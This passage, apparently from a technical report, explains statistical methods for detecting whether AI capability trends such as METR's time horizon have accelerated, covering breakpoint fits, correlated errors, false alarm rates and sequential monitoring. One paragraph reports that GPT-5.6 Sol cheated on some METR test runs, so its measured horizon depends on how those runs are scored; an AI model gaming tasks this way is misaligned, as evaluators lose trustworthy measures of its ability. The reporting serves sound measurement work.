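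A daily maximum stays flat after each record until the next one, when it jumps. If records rise by 12 points a year and come every six months, the daily value is on average 3 points below a line drawn through the records. If they come every two months, it is only 1 point below. More frequent records therefore raise the average daily value by 2 points relative to the line, even though the records rise at the same rate. Interpolating between records removes this gap, but it doesn't change the records themselves, so it doesn't remove the advantage of having more attempts. Using named releases reduces that advantage but requires trusting companies to number their models consistently.

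Both daily versions turn a handful of records into hundreds of points without adding information, so a statistical test that treats those points as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty. Interpolation also can't fill in the days since the last record until the next one arrives, so it is less useful for spotting a change early. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four versions, so release frequency alone probably does not explain its results.

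Missing models can distort the frontier too. METR has limited capacity and does not measure every important release, so a frontier series from METR depends partly on which models its staff had time to test. Its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

### When the instrument changes

METR replaced its original task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which made a relatively small difference. It then recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

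| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but the early ones fell and the late ones rose, which made the line steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR calls this 20 percent more rapid, based on the drop in doubling time, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26 percent. Changing the tasks altered the slope by about as much as automation might have by then. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of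 difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall.

The revision also put a bend into the longer series. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its trend from 2019 combines the old horizons for those models with new ones for later models. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the trend since 2023 became steeper, and a single straight line fitted slightly less well than before. Testing this combined series for a break would partly test the effect of the switch between two versions of the suite. Other fields have the same problem when the rules for recording results change, as they have for software vulnerabilities.

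In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. For each model, it fits an S-curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's program included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and tended to make the horizons of weak models too short and those of strong models too long. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less. A cut of 20 percent is about a third of a doubling. This hardly matters to a trend that spans eight doublings, but the data after a suspected break may span only two, and the mistake would then account for about a sixth of the gain.

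Some weaknesses of the time horizon affect its slope less than its values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to include uncertainty in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by a similar factor shifts the line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. A bias that varies with task length could change the slope. For example, the doubling time could be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

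Near the top of the suite, however, small choices have large effects. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. When METR altered the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The better scores lowered the estimate because they allowed a steeper curve, which crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed a few research-engineering tasks that the model did very well on. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

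The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and according to the news site The Decoder only five take 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. A trend line ending with this model could turn down or rise steeply depending on how those runs are scored. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

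METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks let the test measure more capable models, but they also change the test again, and open-ended tasks may measure a partly different ability. The safest way to connect the old and new results is to run older models on the new tasks, which gets harder as companies withdraw those models. METR gave this as one reason for retesting fewer than half of its models in January.

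### A checklist before testing for a bend

- Choose the scale from the early data, write the choice down, and repeat the analysis on at least one other defensible scale.
- Mark on the chart where new tests enter the index, and treat a break near one of these joins with suspicion.
- Leave out or flag scores close to the floor or ceiling of the tests, and show the margin of error for every point.
- Count the releases and test settings in each year, and repeat the analysis with main releases only.
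- Save a dated copy of the data. After a revision, recalculate the old points as well as the new ones, and do not join two versions without models that have results on both.
- Calculate the slope under each version of the instrument. If a revision alone changes it by 26 percent, a bend of that size in the same series is weak evidence of anything else.

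## Fitting and testing a change of slope

The usual way to look for a bend in a finished series is to fit two straight lines that meet at the breakpoint T:

y = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − T) + error

Here y is the score and t is the date. The term with d is zero until the breakpoint T and grows steadily afterwards, so the slope is b before T and b + d after it. The slope ratio is (b + d) ÷ b, and d is 0 if the slope doesn't change. The error is the scatter around the lines.

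Much recent work with this model comes from climate science, where researchers disagree about whether global warming has sped up again since the 1970s. They have far more data than anyone has on AI but still find a change hard to establish.

### Fitting the lines

If the analyst knows T, ordinary least squares gives formulas for the a, b and d that minimize the sum of squared errors. There is no such formula for T. *MSR-CP* (2026), a study of rainfall in West Bengal, explains that the corner in the function also rules out the direct use of standard gradient-based methods, which need a smooth function. Analysts therefore usually run a grid search, fitting the lines at every candidate date and keeping the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

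Muggeo's method is faster. It starts from a guess at T and fits two lines that may have a gap between them at that date. If the second line starts g points below the first, the true corner probably lies later, and the method moves the guess later by g ÷ d, where d is the change of slope. With a slope change of 7 points a year and a gap of 1.4 points, the guess moves by 0.2 years. The program repeats this until the gap closes. *Classification of abrupt changes along viewing profiles of scientific articles* (2020) applies the method to records of how often people viewed papers. The method needs the number of breakpoints in advance, so that study starts with many and removes those where the slope hardly changes. The method can also stop at a date that fits better than nearby dates but is not the best overall, so a grid search is safer for a short series.

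The joined model has no term for a level jump, so a jump can appear as a change of slope. For example, if 16 quarterly scores rise at exactly 8 points a year, with a single jump of 3 points before the last four, the joined model with its breakpoint at the jump gives slopes of 8.4 and 11.5 points a year. The ratio of these slopes is 1.37, which is more than automation had probably produced by early 2026. Two separately fitted lines would give the correct slope of 8 on both sides and a gap of 3 points between them. But separate lines have an extra parameter to fit, and Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) warn in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* that such fits tend to exaggerate the impression of a changed trend. It makes sense to fit both versions and to be suspicious of a change of slope that appears in only one.

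### A break at a known date

Suppose an index has eight quarterly scores before a known date and eight after it. Separate lines through the two halves have slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, and the scores scatter around each line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of a slope, which measures how far noise alone is likely to move it, is:

standard error = scatter ÷ (spacing × √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12))

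With n = 8 and a spacing of 0.25 years, the standard error of each slope is 1.5 ÷ (0.25 × √42), or 0.93 points a year. The two errors are independent, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 1.31. The slopes differ by 7 points a year, so the t-value, the difference divided by its standard error, is about 5.3.

The threshold at the usual 5 percent significance level is 2.18, from Student's t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom (16 scores minus the four numbers that define the two lines). If the slope had not changed, a t-value as large as 5.3 would occur in about one in 6,000 such series. Joining the lines would not change the 1.31 here, because the breakpoint is exactly in the middle. A series with only a few scores after the break gives a much weaker test, because n(n² − 1) grows roughly as the cube of n.

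Economists often use the Chow test instead, which compares the whole of the two lines:

F = ((S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2) ÷ (S₂ ÷ (n − 4))

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around a single line, S₂ is the same sum around two separate lines, and n is now the total number of scores. A large F means that one line fits much worse than two. The manual for Stata, a statistics program, describes the Chow test as a test of whether any coefficient differs after a specified date, assuming that the errors are independent and have the same distribution throughout. The intercept is one of those coefficients, so a jump in level with no change of slope can produce a large F. Someone interested only in the slope should test the difference in slopes by itself.

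These thresholds apply only if the break date comes from outside the series, such as the day researchers first got access to a new tool. Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007), in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*, write that historical facts can often guide the choice, but that even then the date is likely to be imprecise. Also, an analyst who notices a bend in early 2024 and then finds a product launch in that month has not chosen the date independently of the series. *Recursive and sequential tests of the unit root and trend break hypotheses* (1992) argues for treating break dates as unknown for this kind of reason, even when there is an obvious historical event.

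### Searching for the date

An analyst who tries every date and reports the best one has run many tests. The series of 16 scores has nine possible breakpoints if each side must have at least four scores. Nine independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm 37 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

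Testing for a bend is mathematically difficult because T has no meaning when d is zero, a problem Davies studied in general form. If the line doesn't bend, every breakpoint describes it equally well, and standard theory does not give the distribution of the best result. Quandt proposed using the largest Chow statistic over all the dates as the test statistic, and Andrews later worked out how large it tends to be in long series without a break. Davies instead calculated an upper bound on the probability of a false alarm by adding to the ordinary probability an amount that depends on how much the test statistic varies as the date moves. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) reviews tests for breaks of unknown timing and applies them to another kind of progress series, the productivity of American manufacturing workers.

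The search for a break has to leave out dates near either end of the series, because otherwise the test statistic grows without bound as the series lengthens, and no fixed threshold is valid. Friedrich, Beutner and colleagues (2019) exclude the first and last tenth of their series from the search in *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane*. An analyst therefore cannot use this method to test for a break in the last few months.

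Andrews's published thresholds do not apply to a slope test, because they require explanatory variables that behave in much the same way throughout the series, and time keeps rising. Tables for trends exist, but simulation is simpler and also works for short series. Beaulieu and colleagues used simulation on the HadCRUT record of global temperatures, with 54 yearly values from 1970 to 2023. They fitted a single straight line and estimated the size and correlation of the errors around it. They then generated 100,000 artificial series with the same line and error properties, searched each one for its best breakpoint, and recorded its largest t-value. Five percent of these t-values exceeded 3.11, so that was the threshold, compared with 2.01 for a date fixed in advance.

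In the real series, a break in 2012 gave the largest t-value. Warming was 53 percent faster after that year than before it, but the t-value was only 1.53, below both thresholds. With so much noise and such a short second period, an increase of that size could easily have arisen by chance, but the result does not show that the rate stayed the same.

The example of 16 quarterly scores needs a higher threshold than the 54 yearly values. Dividing the 5 percent false alarm rate by the nine possible dates gives a cautious threshold of about 3.4, which keeps the overall rate at 5 percent or less. The t-value of 5.3 is well above this, so if the errors are independent, the result is weaker after allowing for the search over dates but still significant.

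The date also needs a margin of error. Friedrich and colleagues refit their model to many artificial series to obtain a 95 percent interval for each breakpoint. At Jungfraujoch in the Swiss Alps, the interval runs from August 2005 to January 2007. At Lauder in New Zealand, it covers about 12 years, although that record has 2,550 daily measurements. An interval that wide would include almost any proposed cause. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) finds a break in warming close to 2014 in several datasets, but it calculates the intervals for the slopes as if the chosen date were certain, which makes them too narrow.

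A longer series may have several breaks. Bai and Perron's method tests a model with no break against one with a single break, then one break against two, and stops when another break no longer improves the fit enough. The method's standard thresholds do not apply to trending variables. Kejriwal and Perron's *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend* develops a version for trends that also allows for strongly correlated errors. For most AI series, the data barely support one break, and adding a second usually leaves a segment with only a few models.

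### Correlated errors

The calculation for the example assumes that each error is independent of the last. In a progress series this is doubtful. A lucky test run affects a single score, but a laboratory's discovery of a better training method raises the scores of many later models. In the extreme case, no shock ever fades, and the series is a random walk with drift:

this quarter's score = last quarter's score + constant gain + random shock

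The expected gain is the same every quarter, so the series has no true change of slope, but the shocks accumulate. If several positive shocks fall in the second half, that half rises faster and its points lie close to a steep straight line. The small scatter around the line makes the slope look precise even though it is mostly due to luck. With eight points on each side, the slopes of such a series vary about three times as much as the standard error formula implies. The ordinary t-test would falsely detect a slope change in very roughly half of these series, even for a date chosen in advance.

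The effect on the example is large. In the table, the slopes of 8 and 15 and the visible scatter of 1.5 points stay the same, and only the assumption about how the errors arose changes.

| Errors | Standard error of the difference | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring quarters | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Random walk with drift | 4.1 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the result would pass the ordinary threshold for a date known in advance but not the stricter one for a date found by searching the data. With a random walk, it would pass neither. Correlation also raises the thresholds, because the analyst has to estimate the correlation from the same 16 scores.

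Beaulieu and colleagues show the same effect in real data. When they fitted unjoined lines to the HadCRUT record and treated the errors as independent, they found changes in the 1970s, 2000 and 2012. But the errors around those lines were strongly correlated, so the fit was invalid. When they included the correlation in the model, only the change around 1970 remained.

The most common correction for correlated errors is a robust standard error, which adds up the products of neighbouring residuals and widens the interval when neighbours tend to have the same sign. It works well in long series but poorly in short ones, because it estimates the correlation from the residuals, and fitting the lines removes much of the slow movement that would reveal it. With eight points and a true correlation of 0.5, the residuals from a fitted line show almost no correlation on average. In a series this short,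 a residual plot with no visible pattern is therefore weak evidence that the errors are independent.

Significance thresholds need some correction even for long series. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, analyses 672 monthly temperatures with robust standard errors. The textbook threshold is 1.96, but in his simulations with realistic noise, the correct threshold was 2.5 to 2.6.

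An analyst who was sure that a series was a random walk could compare the average quarterly gain before and after the break and ignore the levels. Analysts usually can't be sure, because a straight line with a break looks much like a random walk. As Carrion-i-Silvestre and colleagues explain, standard tests for a random walk can fail to reject one when the series is actually a broken trend with ordinary noise. Testing for a break therefore requires knowing the type of noise, which the analyst can't identify without knowing about the break.

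Perron and Yabu (2007), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, avoid this circularity by estimating the fraction of each shock, α, that carries over to the next period. They then subtract α times the previous value from each value before fitting the lines. This leaves the levels unchanged when α is 0 and turns them into gains when α is 1. Estimates of α are least reliable near 1, so the method sets any estimate close to 1 to exactly 1. According to the journal version of the paper, the false alarm rate is then about the same for both types of noise, and for known and unknown dates. When the date is unknown, the test uses an exponentially weighted average of the results from all candidate dates rather than only the largest result.

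Sixteen scores provide very little information about α, and no test can make up for that. It is therefore more practical to report the result under several assumptions, as in the table. Shi and Beaulieu (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, did this for the long temperature record of central England. They compared models with independent and correlated errors, and all of them showed a shift to faster warming in the late 1980s. A bend that appears only when the errors are assumed to be independent deserves much less trust.

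Explaining part of the noise can help more than correcting for it. Vera-Valdés includes terms for solar activity and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. He finds a significant acceleration in all five of his temperature datasets with these terms, but in only three without them. For AI scores, the analyst might include a term for the test setting or the developer, though each term uses up degrees of freedom, which are limited in a short series.

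### An interval for the slope ratio

A significant difference between the slopes gives little information about the size of their ratio. In the example the ratio is 15 ÷ 8, or 1.88. Its margin of error extends further above 1.88 than below it, because an error that lowers the first slope changes the ratio more than an equal error that raises it. Dividing the limits for one slope by the limits for the other would make the interval too wide, since both errors are unlikely to be extreme at once.

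Fieller's method finds all the ratios r that the data do not rule out. If the true ratio were r, then the second slope minus r times the first should be close to zero. The interval contains every r that satisfies:

(second slope − r × first slope)² ≤ c² × (SE₂² + r² × SE₁²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two slopes, and c is the threshold, 2.18 here. Solving this as a quadratic equation gives an interval from 1.43 to 2.57. The best estimate of 1.88 is closer to the lower end. So even under the most favourable assumptions, 16 scores with a t-value above 5 are not enough to tell whether progress became 1.5 or 2.5 times as fast.

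If the errors follow a random walk, the same calculation gives an interval from about 0.8 to 9. When the first slope is not clearly different from zero, the interval has no upper limit. This is correct, because the ratio of the slopes can be arbitrarily large if the first slope could be zero. Joined lines need a slightly longer formula because they meet at a shared point, which makes the errors in their slopes correlated.

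Fieller's interval still treats the breakpoint as known, whereas a bootstrap can include the uncertainty of its date. The analyst adds rearranged errors to the fitted lines to make an artificial series, searches it for a breakpoint, and computes the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the ratios form the interval. Friedrich and colleagues point out that shuffling errors one at a time would destroy any correlation between neighbours, so they multiply each error by a random number correlated with the one before. This preserves the pattern and also works when measurements are missing. Other analysts shuffle whole blocks of neighbouring errors. Neither method can recover correlation that fitting the lines has already removed from the errors, so a bootstrap of 16 scores will still tend to give too narrow an interval.

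### A kink or a curve

Automation would probably bend a series gradually, and Vera-Valdés proves that a break test will eventually reject a straight line even when the bend is smooth. A rejection therefore shows that the rate changed, but not that it changed suddenly.

The obvious next step is to fit some smooth curves as well. A quadratic has a slope that rises by the same amount every year, and an exponential has one that rises by the same percentage. A hyperbola of the form k ÷ (t* − t) heads for infinity at the date t*. Information criteria compare such models by rewarding a close fit and penalising extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is:

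BIC = n × ln(S ÷ n) + p × ln(n)

S is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of parameters. The preferred model has the lowest BIC. Beaulieu and colleagues count two parameters for each joined break, one for the new slope and one for the date, and three when the lines need not meet. Leaving out the date would bias the comparison towards the kink. The Akaike criterion (AIC) normally penalises each parameter by 2 instead of ln(n), but this penalty can be misleading when the lines do not meet. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025) proposes a corrected version and applies it to British COVID-19 infections.

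These criteria are much better at rejecting a straight line than at choosing between a kink and a curve. Suppose the series of 16 scores has a kink in the middle, with slopes of 8 and 15 and independent errors. On average, the kinked line then beats the straight line by an overwhelming margin of about 14 BIC points, but a quadratic does less than one point worse than the kinked line. The quadratic captures 94 percent of the improvement from the kink and has one parameter fewer. Vera-Valdés finds a similar pattern in temperatures, where a quadratic has a BIC 41 to 106 points lower than a straight line but only 8 to 22 points lower than a gentler curve, t × log t. He treats the agreement that warming has accelerated as the firm result and leaves the shape open.

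The extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the trend. The table shows extrapolations of four trends, each rising at 8 points a year midway through the first two years and at 15 points a year midway through the next two.

| Shape | Slope at the end of the data | Gain over the next year | Gain over the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Quadratic | 18.5 | 20 | 44 |
| Exponential | 20.5 | 24 | 57 |
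| Hyperbola | 22.6 | 29 | 82 |

The current rate of progress is thus between 15 and 23 points a year, depending on the choice of model, which only later data can settle. The analyst fits each model to the scores up to a cutoff, predicts the scores after it, and compares the prediction errors. Repeating this with later cutoffs prevents one lucky period from deciding the result. The analyst has to choose the breakpoint again each time using only the scores before the cutoff, since a breakpoint chosen from the full series would be based partly on the scores that the kinked line is meant to predict. Epoch AI has compared eight curves, including a kinked line, on its capability scores.

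In the example, the kink and the quadratic differ by about 5 points after one year and 14 after two, and the scatter is 1.5 points. A year of new scores would start to separate them, and two years should do so clearly unless the errors are strongly correlated. A single new score is much less informative. Beaulieu and colleagues fitted their model to temperatures up to 2022 and used it to predict 2023. The 2023 temperature was above the 99th percentile of the prediction in all four datasets, yet when they included it they still found no change of slope after the 1970s.

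## False alarms, missed breaks and the wait for detection

An analyst watching a series for early signs of automation has only a few scores after the suspected change to judge from. If the threshold for reporting a change is low, noise will often cause false alarms, but a high threshold may leave a real change unreported for years. Power is the chance that a test reports a real change of a given size, and detection delay is the time between the change and the report. For a given series, the analyst can shorten the delay only by accepting more false alarms.

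### How long a real change takes to show

In the earlier example, an index had eight quarterly scores before a known break and eight after it, with slopes of 8 and 15 points a year and a scatter of 1.5 points. The table shows the expected t-value at earlier stages, with the two lines fitted separately, and the approximate power of a test at the 5 percent level. The last two columns show the results with twice the scatter.

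| Quarters since the break | Expected t-value, scatter 1.5 | Power | Expected t-value, scatter 3 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 30% | 0.8 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 60% | 1.2 | 20% |
| 6 | 4.1 | 95% | 2.1 | 45% |
| 8 | 5.3 | over 99% | 2.7 | 70% |

After four quarters, an analyst who accepts a false alarm rate of 20 percent has about an 85 percent chance of detecting the change. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the chance is about 25 percent. Joining the lines at the break helps a little, raising the expected t-value after three quarters from 1.6 to 2.1, but it assumes the level did not jump.

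Doubling the scatter halves every t-value. An analyst who wants an 80 percent chance of detection then has to wait ten quarters instead of five. Waiting longer eventually stops helping, because the slope before the break is estimated from only eight scores and stays uncertain. With a scatter of 3, the expected t-value cannot exceed 3.8, however many scores are added later.

The change of slope that automation may have produced by early 2026 is much smaller than the one in the example. If the slope rises from 8 to 10.4, a ratio of 1.3, the power after two years is only about 40 percent, even with a scatter of 1.5. Three years of quarterly scores on each side would raise it to about 90 percent. A report of "no change" should give the smallest change the test would probably have detected. With eight scores on each side, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if the slope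 ratio is at least 1.5. These figures assume independent errors and a known date of change, so real delays will usually be longer.

An analyst who raises the alarm after only three quarters will also almost always overestimate the acceleration. At that stage, the two estimated slopes must differ by about 10 points a year to pass the threshold, while the true difference is 7.

### The newest score

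The last score affects the fitted slope more when the line is fitted to fewer scores. If it is 1.5 points too high, it adds 3 points a year to a slope fitted to three quarterly scores, 1.8 to one fitted to four, and 0.5 to one fitted to eight. In a series still rising at 8 points a year, one moderately lucky score can raise the slope fitted to the last three scores to 11 points a year.

The simplest check is to refit the lines without the last score. A stricter rule is to raise an alarm only if the break still appears when the lines are refitted with the next score, which delays detection by one quarter. Waiting reduces false alarms by less than one might expect, because the two fits share most of their data.

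Dating a change is also hard when it falls near the end of a series. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, simulated series of 100 observations with a jump in the average. On average, the usual least-squares method placed a jump in the middle of the series about one observation too late, but it placed a jump at the 95th observation 25 observations too early. Their alternative, which adds up forecast errors backwards from the newest, still placed the later jump 10 observations too early. Errors of that size could easily mislead an analyst who compares the date of a recent break with the release date of an AI tool.

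### A simulated early warning for AI

Ho and colleagues tested their benchmark index as an early warning system on simulated data, where they knew when progress accelerated. The capability of the simulated AI models rose linearly, then suddenly began rising at a faster linear rate, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years and the acceleration starts in 2027. Each model takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the researchers discard scores below 5 or above 95 percent.

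They then gave their fitting program only the benchmark scores, not the true capabilities. The program estimated each model's capability, and a second step fitted two joined lines to the frontier models' estimates and chose the breakpoint. The system reported an acceleration if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a threshold. They set this threshold to 2 when they later applied the method to real scores.

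They varied the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times), the noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that accelerated (25 or 100 percent). With baseline noise and all models accelerating, the system detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and the wait was on average 4.1 times as long at the highest level as at the lowest. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, and an eightfold speed-up took slightly longer to detect than a fourfold one.

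When Ho and colleagues ran the system on data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Their appendix does not break the rates down by condition. Epoch AI's public summary of the work repeats the claim of reliable detection within two to three months but omits the false alarm rate.

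The speed and the false alarms probably both arise because the rule uses the slope ratio but not its margin of error. Suppose that, for the index in the earlier example, an analyst has eight quarterly scores with a true slope of 8 and reports an acceleration whenever the slope since a fixed date is more than twice the slope before it.

| Quarters since the date | False alarm, scatter 1.5 | False alarm, scatter 3 | Detection of a true doubling |
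|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| 3 | 4% | 19% | 50% |
| 4 | under 1% | 11% | 50% |
| 8 | almost never | 3% | 50% |

The rule can detect a real doubling after only two quarters, but at that point it also gives many false alarms. In a single check, its detection rate stays at 50 percent however long the analyst waits, because an estimate of a true ratio of 2 is as likely to fall below 2 as above it. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops at the first crossing will soon catch most real doublings, but will also get many false alarms. Searching for the breakpoint causes more false alarms, since the program can choose whichever recent stretch is steepest.

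An acceleration also leaves very little evidence in its first two months. Capability in the real data rose by about 0.55 units a year. If that rate doubled, the frontier would be only 0.09 units above its old path after two months, while a single model's capability scatters by 0.05 units in the example settings. Requiring the whole margin of error for the ratio to lie above 1 would give fewer false alarms but would usually take longer to detect an acceleration.

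Detection is also easier in the simulation than in reality, because every simulated acceleration starts on a single date. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual and need methods designed for them. A gradual acceleration would take longer to detect, since most of the increase in slope comes late.

### What an alarm is worth

A false alarm rate of 38 percent does not mean that 62 percent of alarms are real. That share also depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that progress has accelerated, and the system detects 90 percent of real accelerations. Both figures are assumptions for illustration. Then:

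chance that an alarm is real = (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 0.21

In 1,000 such situations, the system would raise 90 correct alarms and 342 false ones. An alarm should therefore raise the analyst's estimate from 10 to about 21 percent. With a false alarm rate of 14 percent, the estimate would rise to 42 percent, and with a rate of 54 percent, to 16 percent. If the analyst had strong reasons to expect an acceleration and started from 50 percent, the original system's alarm would raise the estimate to 70 percent.

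The absence of an alarm is more informative here. Only 10 of the 568 situations without an alarm would involve a real acceleration, so the estimated probability of one falls from 10 percent to below 2 percent. But this assumes a detection rate of 90 percent, which would be far too high for a bend of 1.3.

A second alarm from an independent series with the same error rates would raise the estimate from 21 to 38 percent. An alarm from an index that shares benchmarks or AI models with the first would raise it less. Ho and colleagues recommend the system as a way to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They call the detection method "ad hoc" and suggest that statistical methods for sequential data might do better.

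### Looking again and again

Sequential methods account for repeated testing, which the tests in the previous section do not. If an analyst runs a test at the 5 percent level after every new score, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In the simplest case, a test on the average of independent errors, five equally spaced tests produce at least one false alarm 14 percent of the time. The rate rises to 19 percent with ten tests and 25 percent with twenty.

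Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that a test designed for a single use will eventually report a nonexistent break with probability one if an analyst repeats it whenever new data arrive. A sequential method avoids this by setting a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

### Cumulative-sum charts

One widely used sequential method is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control. It adds up small departures from the expected path, so that several weak signals in the same direction can produce an alarm. The inputs are a baseline trend, the scatter around it, an allowance k and a threshold h. To detect an upward change, the analyst proceeds as follows:

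1. Fit a line to the old scores and extend it into the future.
2. Subtract the predicted value from each new score and divide by the scatter.
3. Subtract k from the result, add it to the running total, and reset the total to zero if it is negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds h.

Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 4 or 5. If the slope in the example changes from 8 to 15 immediately after the eighth score, the next three scores lie on average 1.2, 2.3 and 3.5 standard deviations above the old line. The total rises to 0.7, 2.5 and then 5.5, so the alarm comes in the third quarter on average. With k = 0.5, h = 4 and an exactly correct baseline, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 340 scores.

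The chart's main weakness is its baseline. A factory can often measure a process's normal state very precisely, but an analyst of AI progress may have only eight scores. Suppose the analyst underestimates the old slope by one standard error, 0.93 points a year. New scores then drift further above the extended line although the true slope hasn't changed, and the chart typically gives a false alarm by the seventh quarter. Correlated errors also cause trouble, because one lasting shock raises every later score and the chart counts it each time. An analyst who thinks shocks last should chart the quarterly gains instead of the scores.

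### Monitoring boundaries

Chu and colleagues keep the running sum but allow for the uncertainty of the baseline and raise the threshold as time passes. The inputs are a training period without a change and the false alarm rate, α, that the analyst will accept for the entire period of monitoring. In the version that Otto and Breitung write out, the procedure is:

1. Fit the line to all scores so far and predict the next one.
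2. Divide the prediction error by a factor that allows for the uncertainty of the fitted line.
3. Add the result to the sum of all such errors since monitoring began, then refit the line.
4. Raise an alarm when the size of the sum crosses this boundary:

|sum| ÷ (scatter × √T) > √(r × (ln r − ln α²)), where r = t ÷ T

T is the number of training scores and t is the number of scores so far, including the training period. With eight training scores and α at 5 percent, the sum has to exceed 8.3 standard deviations after three new scores and 9.6 after six. In the example it averages 4.2 after three quarters and 10.5 after six, so the alarm comes in about the sixth quarter, three quarters later than on the CUSUM chart. In return, the chance of a false alarm stays at about 5 percent even if monitoring never ends. This holds only if the errors are independent and the analyst knows the scatter, and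 an estimate of the scatter from eight scores can easily be wrong by 30 percent.

Refitting causes part of the delay, because the line predicts new scores better once it is fitted to scores from after the change. In the example, the sixth score lies 7 standard deviations above the original line, but the refitted line's prediction error is only about 2.2 standard deviations.

The method is also slower when the change comes late, because the sum then includes many old errors that are only noise. Otto and Breitung simulated a jump in the average with 200 training observations. The method of Chu and colleagues took 70 observations to detect a jump that came 100 observations into monitoring, and 137 when it came 1,000 observations in. Otto and Breitung's own method sums the errors over every possible stretch ending at the newest score, and it took 28 and 81 observations in the same two cases.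 On daily US COVID-19 cases from 2020, it detected the second and third waves between 2 and 16 days before the conventional sum did. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) address the same problem by estimating the trend from a moving window of recent data, which also performed better in their simulations when the change came late.

An analyst monitoring for a limited time can use a "closed-ended" scheme, which uses the whole false alarm allowance within that time. *Real-time monitoring with RCA models* (2023) describes both closed-ended and open-ended schemes and notes that they require a training period free of change. This requirement is the method's main weakness when applied to AI. Knorre, Wagner and Grupe (2020), in *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions*, write that the training period is known, or "at least assumed", to meet it. If AI was already speeding up research during that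 period, the baseline is too steep and a later acceleration looks smaller. Starting the baseline earlier avoids this but may bring in older benchmarks and other differences in measurement.

### Bayesian online detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate how probable it is that the last change happened one score ago, two scores ago, and so on. They call the number of scores since the last change the run length. The analyst has to supply a statistical model of the scores within a run, prior beliefs about its parameters, and a hazard H, the chance of a change at any given step. Each new score then leads to four calculations:

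1. For every possible run length, predict the new score from the scores in that run alone.
2. Multiply the probability of each run length by how likely the new score was under its prediction.
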